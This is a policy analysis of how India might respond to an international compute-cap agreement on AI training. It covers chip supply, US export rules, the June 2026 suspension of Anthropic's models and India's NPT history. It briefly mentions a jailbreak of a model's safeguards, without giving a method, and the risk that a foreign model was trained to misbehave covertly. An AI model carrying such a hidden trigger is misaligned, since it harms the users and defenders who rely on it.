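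Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, which is more than seven times as dense. If speed depended only on the number of transistors, India would need at least two million 28-nanometre chips to replace the 290,000 H100s in a frontier run. In practice it would need more, because older transistors also switch more slowly.

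At its planned 50,000 wafers a month, Dholera could make two million chips in a few months. But India has no HBM for them, and no one has ever made that many chips work together on one training run. The chips would also use several times as much electricity for the same work. A few thousand of them might be enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but making even those would depend on the plant's foreign machines and chemicals.

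Vaishnaw has spoken of India eventually making 3- and 2-nanometre chips. India would need ASML's most advanced machines to do this at a reasonable cost, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell them to China. India could expect the same refusal if it stayed outside the agreement. Chinese companies have made 7-nanometre chips without those machines, but they had decades of experience and much larger subsidies. India is unlikely to have its own supply of competitive training chips before the late 2030s, even if it remains on good terms with its suppliers.

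### The memory shortage

Memory is scarce even for countries that face no restrictions. HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have moved production to HBM as AI companies ordered more, which has made ordinary memory scarce and expensive too. A new memory plant takes two years or more to build.

The largest customers reserve supply years ahead, so smaller buyers wait. Gokul N A, who founded the robotics company CynLr, told Business Standard in October that prices for industrial-grade chipsets sometimes change by a factor of two or three while a team waits for its order. Ashish Taneja of growX ventures, which invested in CynLr, thinks losing months hurts more than using a chip that is a generation old.

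Chip suppliers have more orders than they can fill, which limits how fast India could prepare for a cut-off. The shortage also gives the agreement's members an easy way to apply pressure, because suppliers would lose little by dropping Indian customers.

### What American rules have allowed

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a near-total ban. India was in the second tier with most of the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for each second-tier country as 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This allowed about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027, and a country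 could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

A company could get a separate and much larger allowance if it became a "national validated end user". It had to make verifiable commitments on physical security and cybersecurity, and give assurances against uses that violate human rights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its supply chain also had to be independent of countries such as China, according to Takshashila Institution. The allowance would have grown eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027, to about 320,000 H100s, according to *Computational Resource Control* from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi.

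The quotas therefore restricted India as a whole more tightly than they restricted any company Washington approved. Yotta's first Blackwell cluster, at about 52,000 H100-equivalents, would by itself have used up the basic national quota, but an approved Indian company could have bought enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Takshashila Institution thought approval implausible without an agreement between the Indian and US governments, so the United States would have had a say in whether India could build a frontier cluster.

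None of this took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* attributes the decision to the burden of compliance and the damage the rule would have done to relations with second-tier countries.

The current US rules date from 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinds the diffusion rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US export-control office sees a high risk of diversion. Exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the US regulations also still require licences. India is in none of these groups, so an ordinary Indian buyer appears to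 need no licence.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes an earlier, stricter draft under which exporters would have needed pre-authorisation to ship more than 1,000 GB300s, even to 18 allied countries. Buyers of 200,000 or more would in effect have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

The November rule does affect Indian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The supplier needs a licence above 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before the rule, American controls largely did not cover remote use, following an official opinion from 2009.

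This control is a useful precedent for enforcing a compute cap. It still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator that changes its customers may need a new licence. The United States could use the same method to bar Indian companies from renting American chips for training runs above a cap.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

India also belongs to Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to build supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that do not depend on China. India was not in the initial group (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*), but it joined on 20 February 2026 at the New Delhi summit. The founding declaration commits members to shared prosperity, technological progress, economic security and the use of "trusted technology", but it does not guarantee any of them a supply of GPUs.

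Pax Silica had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the summer, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes criticism that the grouping is non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best available forum of its kind.

On 15 November 2026 India and nine other members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to the US State Department's summary, quoted in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect them together. The technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could create military or economic dangers if stolen, illicitly transferred or acquired by hostile actors.

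The signatories will set up working groups. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists five proposed subjects, including supply-chain cooperation and AI security. According to the small news site Makhana Mornings, the declaration does not name China or give its signatories automatic access to controlled technology.

India has made a political commitment to help stop the illicit transfer of AI technology. China is the obvious concern today. But if the other signatories later joined an agreement on training, they might argue that sending chips to a training run it prohibited was also an illicit transfer, though India could reply that it had never accepted the ban.

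India also has a spoken assurance from American officials. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, as saying in June that the officials had mentioned "that access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". They gave it shortly after the US government abruptly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The assurance covers technology that India already has, and nothing suggests that the officials were thinking of a treaty. If the US decided to enforce one, it would probably not keep the assurance.

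### If the United States joins and India does not

The United States could cut India off quickly. The November rule lets the Commerce Department add countries to the licence list without new legislation, after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. The rule took effect for the first five countries three days after it appeared, and only some shipments already on their way got a 30-day exemption.

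Because American law reaches beyond the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would not all need to act. If they were members too, India would have no alternative source of advanced chips, HBM or the machines that make them. Nvidia would also stop sending engineers, replacement GPUs and software updates.

Foreign companies in India might escape the ban. The new licence requirement exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sales. A similar rule for India would cut off Reliance and Yotta but let Google and Meta keep equipping their sites in Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar, under whatever limits the agreement placed on them.

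The members might also prefer to keep selling chips to India, but with conditions. They could supply any Indian company that accepted inspections and a limit on its training runs, as the diffusion rule would have done with validated end users. Nuclear suppliers have accepted a comparable arrangement with India since 2008. India would stay out of the agreement, but the companies running its main data centres would follow much of it.

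### How long installed chips would stay useful

GPUs keep working when their maker stops supporting them, and Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switch. Indian engineers would have to fix security holes and bugs in Nvidia's software themselves, which gets harder as the software ages. India could make or import most of the replacement pumps, fans and power supplies, but it could not replace a GPU. Because the HBM sits in the same package as the processor, a memory fault that engineers cannot work around means losing the whole GPU.

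Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough upper limit on chip losses. About half of the interruptions came from GPUs or their memory. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 1.2 per cent of its GPUs in 54 days, or 8 per cent a year. The real rate is probably lower, because engineers can clear many such faults with a restart.

chips still working after t years = starting number × (1 − yearly loss)^t

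The table applies the 8 per cent rate to 20,000 GB300s, about the size of the fleet Reliance expects to finish in early 2027. The last two columns compare a 90-day run with a frontier that stays at 10^27 FLOP and with one that keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Years after the cut-off | GPUs still working | Share of a frozen frontier | Share of a growing frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 16% | 16% |
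| 1 | 18,400 | 14% | 3% |
| 3 | 15,600 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13,200 | 10% | Under 0.01% |

The chips would therefore keep working long after they stopped being competitive. If members supervised large training runs but let them keep growing, an isolated India would be far behind within a year or two.

A freeze would change this. Developers usually keep runs to a few months because better chips and methods soon overtake a slow one, but an outsider facing a frozen frontier could afford to wait. The time needed for 10^27 FLOP on the new cluster would be:

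10^27 ÷ (20,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

Chip failures would lengthen the training run by about a month. To make up for the lost chips, India's methods would need to improve by only about 9 per cent a year, and recent progress has been many times faster. An Indian team might then match the 2026 frontier with hardware that looks inadequate in an estimate that assumes a 90-day run. The team would still need the skills to keep such a long run stable, and the agreement's members would have well over a year to notice it and respond.

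India could exceed a low cap for much longer, since it could lose more than 99 per cent of the cluster and still be above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### If the United States also stays outside

An agreement without the United States could do little to stop American chips from reaching India. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they would be reluctant to block Nvidia's sales. If South Korea did withhold HBM, Micron could supply some, but the shortage would get much worse.

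The US government has commercial reasons to keep selling. In December 2025 it allowed exports of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes this as a policy of staying ahead at the frontier while using foreign sales to pay for the next advance. Business Standard's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (2026) reports that US licensing data show approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and that the Pentagon later added some of them to its list of companies linked to China's military. Since the US government approves sales to these companies, it would be unlikely to deny India chips for rejecting a treaty that the US had also rejected.

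India would remain exposed to American policy, however. The US government could slow deliveries in a trade dispute or demand that Indian companies drop Chinese customers. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) points to dependence on foreign software frameworks and platforms as well as foreign computing. In this case, the risk to India's supply comes mainly from its relations with the United States and has little to do with the agreement.

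### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

The most practical substitute is to buy chips early, while an agreement is being negotiated, which would probably take months or years. Yotta's planned 95,000 GPUs would serve as a stockpile if they arrived before a cut-off, and they would earn money in the meantime. A government purchase on that scale would cost billions of dollars, and ministers would have to defend it before any cut-off had happened. It would also look like preparation to defy the agreement, and the United States might respond by restricting exports during the talks.

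Smuggling has worked for some Chinese buyers. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face new US curbs because they served as transshipment points. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

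India would find it hard to copy this on a large scale. The newest chips come in cabinets that weigh well over a tonne and need specialists to install them. A frontier run would require about 1,600 cabinets, and Nvidia and American officials would easily notice if a shipment of that size went missing. The US government has said it will consider import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. An Indian government that had just signed the San Francisco Declaration would risk far more than its chip supply. But two cabinets would be enough to exceed the draft treaty's cap in about 80 days, and a private buyer might get them without official help.

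Chinese chips are an option only if China is outside the agreement too, and under MIRI's draft, China would help lead it. Even if China were willing to sell, India would be relying on a rival instead of a partner. India has kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G networks since soldiers from the two countries fought on their border in 2020. Huawei's Ascend 910C, from 2025, has about four-fifths of the H100's peak speed, so a 100-day frontier run would need roughly 370,000 of them at the same utilisation. Newer Ascends are faster, but Chinese developers want them too. Indian teams would also have to move their training software from Nvidia's tools to Huawei's. The United States has warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere may breach its export controls.

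## Why would India want a frontier model of its own, and what would it risk?

India wants its own AI mainly because a foreign government can cut off access to the best models, as the United States did for 19 days in June 2026. But a model that protects India against a cutoff could take several hundred times less compute to train than a frontier model. If India trained a frontier model in defiance of an agreement, it could also lose part of its software exports to the United States, which are worth more than $100 billion a year. So far the government has paid for smaller models and promoted applications.

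### The withdrawal of June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's most powerful models at the time, and they have the same underlying abilities. Anthropic reserves Mythos for selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable has more safeguards and is for general use.

In April, the Indian payments companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs asked Anthropic to let them test an early version of Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that India lost access to the model shortly after gaining it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

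On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, but it thought the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

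India accounts for 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. The order probably did little direct damage to Indian companies, because Fable had been widely available for only about a week and Anthropic's other models kept working. It had more effect on their planning. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) describes a continuity problem for banks, telecom companies and public agencies, which were building important work on systems that could disappear without warning.

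Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, says he obtained the American assurance of continued access when he raised the problem of an AI "kill switch" at a Pax Silica summit in Washington later in June. He also told Seth that the Americans were considering reviewing models before release. That weakens the assurance, because a review could keep a new model from India without cutting off anything India already had. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not a special case.

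In late June the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). India may have waited longer for Mythos. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported on 6 July that the Indian government was building its own means of testing critical software instead of waiting for access.

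### What Indians proposed

The case for an Indian frontier model is that anything less would leave the country dependent on others where it matters most. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam wrote that countries should not confuse access to AI with ownership of it, according to Business Today (2026). Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, wants the government to put Rs 50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year into Indian AI. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes this and other proposals.

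Pai's fund would be more than twice the size of the proposed national frontier fund, and it would recur every year. If a developer spent all of it on compute and put 10 to 23 per cent into the final run, as in Denain and Wu's estimates, it would have between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion for that run. At the rental prices used so far, that amount would buy between a quarter of a 2026 frontier run and slightly more than a whole one. The fund would fall behind quickly if the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, but it might be enough if an agreement froze the frontier and India could still get the chips.

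Others would rely on open-weight models, which appeal because they are free and no government can take them back. Outlook Business reports that Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, called for India to find its own way but advised Indian organisations to explore smaller models, both domestic and open-source. Stan also reports calls to use Chinese models. In January 2025 Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said India would host models from China's DeepSeek on Indian servers.

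Hosting a Chinese model in India keeps users' data away from China. But the developer could still have trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and nobody has a reliable test for this. That risk could be acceptable for a shop's customer service, but not for an air-defence unit.

Others would have India build applications and use its market as leverage. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, argue that putting AI to practical use could create more value than competing to build the largest models. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, adds that India is too important for any global AI company to ignore, and cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States.

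India's loss of access in June counts against this argument. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, but the government that made the decision was worried about security and had no Indian sales to protect. Market size gives India more influence over companies. It gave Anthropic a reason to press for a quick reversal, and it would give American cloud companies a reason to oppose sanctions on India.

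Many of these people also have a commercial interest in their advice. Sarvam sells Indian models, while TCS has an alliance with Anthropic and is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, the columnist Srinivasan (2026) argues that India should own enough of each layer of AI, from chips to applications, that no single foreign decision can stop a hospital or a court from working. Srinivasan does not think India must either build a frontier model or remain a customer forever. Under the proposal, India would have at least two credible models of its own and tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030. This is the most practical of the proposals, because engineers can test a fallback by switching off the foreign service for a day.

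### What the government decided

The government first asked the think tank NITI Aayog to review India's AI strategy, find the gaps and recommend ways to fill them (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). The results could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. Karandikar, the NITI Aayog member, said the withdrawal showed that India must become self-reliant, but conceded that the country lacked chips and was behind on infrastructure (PSU Watch, *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*).

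By early December none of this had led to funding for a frontier training run. Vaishnaw told reporters on 6 November that the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world", especially in farming, health and education (Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). The Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report, had already recommended building several models for particular sectors rather than a single frontier model, as Kapoor and Saad note.

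Spending has followed the same course. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for the IndiaAI Mission in 2025–26 but cut this to Rs 800 crore during the year, and it allotted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, according to Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026). Together with the Rs 19 crore spent in 2024–25, the reduced budget and the new allotment bring the three-year sum to about 18 per cent of the five-year total. These figures all predate June, so the February 2027 budget will be the first real evidence of whether the withdrawal changed the government's priorities.

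Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* lists planned support for 12 model builders. The amounts add up to Rs 2,194 crore, or about $240 million, with nearly half for BharatGen. The amount listed for Sarvam equals its whole compute bill, but the state reportedly pays only 40 per cent of that bill, so the true subsidy may be lower. Even the full sum is about a quarter of the lowest estimate for renting the compute for one frontier training run.

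Officials sometimes speak more ambitiously. On 12 June, hours before the American order, Krishnan said India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature". He was launching a 14-billion-parameter video generator, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). The remark is better evidence of national pride than of a plan to train at the frontier.

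### The security motive

The clearest move towards Indian models is in defence. Senior officials said in November that the government would probably push for their use in defence and aerospace, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). It might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether. The defence sector is already developing language models that run on equipment in the field without connecting to outside networks.

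A military cannot depend on a service that another government could switch off during a war. India fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025, and in 2020 its soldiers died in a border clash with China. Rahul Singh, then a deputy chief of the Indian army, said in July 2025 that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments during the May fighting. Another general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, later said the army had used AI in that conflict to combine intelligence and predict threats. This kind of work depends much more on secure systems and good military data than on a very large model.

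Major General Dilawar Singh, in *The Anthropic Suspension* (2026), goes further, describing frontier AI as basic infrastructure for national defence. His claim is most convincing for cybersecurity. An attacker with a stronger model than the defender's may find flaws that the defender's model misses, however well that model used to perform. Chinese developers are well ahead of Indian ones, and Pakistan could use their models. India would then need to stay fairly close to the frontier, or have reliable access to someone else's frontier model, to protect its banks and power grid.

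An agreement that included China would remove part of this motive by stopping China from training larger models. But China would keep its existing models, all of them stronger than India's. By joining, India would accept a lasting disadvantage against a rival that, under MIRI's draft, would also hold a veto. Members could offer India their best models for cyber defence in return. After June, Indian officials would want more than a spoken promise that the offer would last.

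### What defiance could cost

India's losses would depend mostly on whether the United States belonged to the agreement and chose to punish India. If it did, the most export revenue at risk would be in IT services. The industry body Nasscom put India's technology exports at about $224 billion in 2024–25, and estimates of the American share range from just over half to about 60 per cent.

| What India could lose | Approximate size |
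|---|---|
| Technology and IT-services exports to the US | $110–135 billion a year |
| Goods exports to the US | $86 billion a year |
| Investment pledged by Google, Microsoft and Amazon | $67.5 billion by about 2030, some of it for retail |
| GPUs in Yotta's planned orders | About $12 billion |
| Access to American AI models | No reliable estimate |

The figure for Yotta combines the $7.5 billion for its Rubin chips with about $4.3 billion for 45,000 GB300s, assuming the same price per chip as in its first cluster. Losing chips would hurt India's AI ambitions more than losing anything else in the table, because India could recover the other items after a settlement but not the lost years of computing. Chips are, however, a small part of the wider economy's exposure.

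India would not lose all of these exports. American companies rely on Indian engineers and could not replace them quickly, and foreign companies employ about 1.9 million people in their own Indian offices. But losing a tenth of its technology exports would cost India $11 billion to $13.5 billion a year, more than the $9 billion price of a cluster for one frontier training run. In 2025 a US senator proposed a 25 per cent tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work, and a similar tax aimed at India alone could do a lot of damage without a total ban.

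Recent experience suggests that the United States would be willing to penalise India. In August 2025 it raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. India kept buying the oil for months before the two governments reached a trade deal in February 2026, so it will accept heavy penalties for a policy it values. But the cheap oil saved India money, and frontier training would be expensive even without sanctions.

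Losing American models would hurt the IT companies most, since they compete with foreign firms that would still have them. If they lost 5 per cent of their worldwide exports, that would be about $11 billion a year. Open-weight models would reduce the damage, especially if an agreement had stopped foreign models from improving quickly.

These losses would also fall on people with political influence. An Indian startup that broke a compute cap might gain a better model, but the penalty would reach TCS, Infosys and many of the industry's 6 million employees. They would have strong reason to press the government to stop the startup. Kapoor and Saad warn more generally that a sudden attempt at sovereignty would isolate India without fixing its shortages of chips, models and data centres.

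If the United States also stayed outside the agreement, most of this risk would disappear. The remaining members could still restrict trade, but few of them buy as much from India as the United States does.

### Does sovereign AI require frontier scale?

Sovereign AI here means models and computing that a country can keep using even if foreigners withdraw access. India could have that without training a model, by storing open-weight models and keeping enough chips to run them.

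The number of chips is manageable. Suppose 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 words, on a model with 32 billion active parameters like Kimi K2. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the daily total would be:

2 × 32 billion × 10,000 × 100 million ≈ 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day

An H100 at 20 per cent utilisation, a cautious assumption for this kind of work, performs about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP a day. About 3,700 H100s could meet the demand if people spread their use evenly over the day, or 11,000 if demand at busy hours were three times the average. The IndiaAI Mission's pool has 38,000 GPUs, though many are weaker than an H100. AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots do, so a country that used agents for its office work would need many more chips.

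Whether training a sovereign model would break an agreement depends on where the members set the cap.

| What India might do | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI's draft | A cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store an open-weight model | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train a 27-billion-parameter open model further on 1 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | Banned | Allowed |
| Train a model like Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Allowed |
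| Train a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed |
| Match the 2026 frontier | 10^27 | Banned | Banned |

The second row assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. The training in that row is banned because it exceeds the lower limit that the draft treaty sets for existing models. Teaching an open model Indian languages could therefore break the treaty even if the result were no better at science or programming than the original. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, India could train a trillion-parameter model with about 30 times the compute used to train Kimi K2 and still comply. A government that wanted only continuity of service would have a strong reason to reject the draft treaty but very little reason to reject the 10^26 cap.

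India's aims could still grow. Of the 20 models the Mission supports, eight are small language models and 12 are larger ones that also handle images or sound, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The programme is still adding models, most recently Chariot-1 on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Sarvam plans a model about ten times the size of its current largest. Customers compare Indian models with the best foreign ones, so a company that starts by offering a reliable fallback will be under pressure to catch up. That pressure would ease if an agreement stopped foreign models from improving, but it would grow much stronger if members kept improving theirs while asking India to stop.

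## What does India's refusal of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show?

The refusal shows that India will turn down a major security treaty it considers unfair and accept decades of restrictions as a result. It is weaker evidence that India would train frontier AI in defiance of an agreement. After refusing the NPT, India waited six years to explode a nuclear device and thirty to declare itself a nuclear power. It could also make its own plutonium, whereas it has to import AI chips.

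### The bargain and the cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them. They also accept safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear plants and checks their accounts of nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and every member undertakes to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

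The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, in the wording reproduced by East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years, having exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. India already had a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, but it had not exploded a device, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. A later test would not change its class.

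### Why India refused

India had helped to launch the negotiations. IDSA's *NPT@50* recounts that six days before the Chinese test, India's UN representative asked the General Assembly to put non-proliferation on the agenda. In November 1965 the Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which set out principles that India and other non-aligned countries had pressed for, including balanced obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

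India's foreign minister, Chagla, promised to sign a treaty that met these principles. He also told Parliament that India was in an unusual position because it had no nuclear-armed ally, could build a bomb, and faced a hostile neighbour that already had one (Chagla, 1967, *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). When the opposition politician Ram Manohar Lohia compared the nuclear powers to Brahmins and everyone else to the lowest caste, Chagla replied that India belonged to "an intermediate caste".

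India objected to the draft treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union produced. Haksar (1968), Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's secretary, set out the objections for her in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The treaty did nothing to stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, which diplomats called vertical proliferation. It imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons, and it could hamper their civil nuclear programmes. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, was not going to sign. A year earlier, Gandhi had said that India opposed the treaty because of the danger of Chinese atomic blackmail, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *India Against Ban*.

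Before refusing the NPT, India sought a guarantee against nuclear attack. In April 1967 L. K. Jha, another of Gandhi's officials, visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for one, but the three governments preferred to make declarations through the UN Security Council. Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, explained why India's negotiators found these inadequate. The declarations covered only states that joined the NPT, expressed an intention to help without a binding commitment, and relied on the Security Council, where a veto could block action.

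Husain was also frank about tactics in his top-secret note, calling the complaint about vertical proliferation "purely tactical" because most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He advised India not to propose amendments, because that might imply a commitment to sign if others accepted them. He also advised against making too much of the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond with better assurances and remove India's reason for refusing. In his final instructions, Haksar told the delegation to vote for improvements on disarmament and then explain that they did not go far enough.

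IDSA is probably half right to conclude that India used idealistic language to disguise the pursuit of national interest. Officials seem to have believed that the NPT was unfair and also to have found its unfairness useful. In his note, Haksar complained at length about unequal treatment and compared the NPT with the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, which India had also refused to sign because it considered the terms unequal. Husain wanted the atomic energy department to work out how to improve the NPT in case India had to sign it one day. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore be careful about making concessions to India before it has promised to sign in return.

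Gandhi told the Lok Sabha (1968), the lower house of Parliament, that "enlightened self-interest" and national security would guide the decision on whether to sign. She warned that India might lose foreign aid if it refused. India had recently relied on American grain to get through two droughts. Canada, which had supplied India's main research reactor, pressed it to sign and then lost hope, according to a US embassy cable in the National Security Archive. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was among the 21 states that abstained.

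In the same speech, Gandhi said that India did not intend to make nuclear weapons. India was refusing to give up the option but had not yet decided to use it.

### What the 1974 test cost

India exploded its first nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided these for peaceful purposes, but under agreements from the 1950s with weak controls. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

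The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their rules. In 1978 the United States passed a law that barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states unless they put all their nuclear plants under safeguards. The NSG adopted the same rule in 1992. India would not put its military plants under safeguards, so it lost access to most foreign reactors and fuel.

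India kept building reactors by itself, but slowly. It aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. By 2008 its plants were running at about half capacity because they were short of uranium.

The restrictions spread to other technologies. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer, partly because such machines can help design weapons. India set up a public laboratory, C-DAC, which built a parallel computer called PARAM by 1991. The project succeeded, but the computer's processors came from a British company. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, withdrew from a deal to transfer the technology for a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns very cold liquid fuel. India did not successfully fly its own version until 2014.

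### Why India tested again in 1998

After its first nuclear test in 1974, India could make nuclear weapons but carried out no further tests for more than two decades. Kennedy (2011), in *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, argues that Indian leaders could be patient because the superpowers gave them implicit support against China. That support faded in the late 1980s, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's proposals for disarmament failed. India then built a small undeclared arsenal.

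India disliked two later treaty decisions. In 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, which made its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions. India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, but it refused to sign. The nuclear powers had already carried out over 2,000 tests, could keep refining their weapons with computer simulations, and would not accept a timetable for disarmament. In *Statement re*, Foreign Minister Gujral (1996) described the government's position as a national consensus.

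The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) could take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it, and India was one of them. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998) calls this clause coercive and blames China for it. The clause gave India a veto over a treaty it did not want, and the CTBT has never entered into force. An AI agreement would be safer if it could start without India.

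India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, breaking no treaty it had signed. Pakistan responded with its own tests two weeks later. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, argues that India had little choice because the permanent NPT had legitimised five countries' weapons, China was helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, and most other states were protected by some country's nuclear deterrent.

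Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, disputed the security case, arguing that relations with China had improved and that the nuclear threat to India had fallen over the previous decade. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* accepts that Indian leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as essential to security, but adds that the public was eager for international recognition. It also says that another government might well have tested nuclear weapons eventually.

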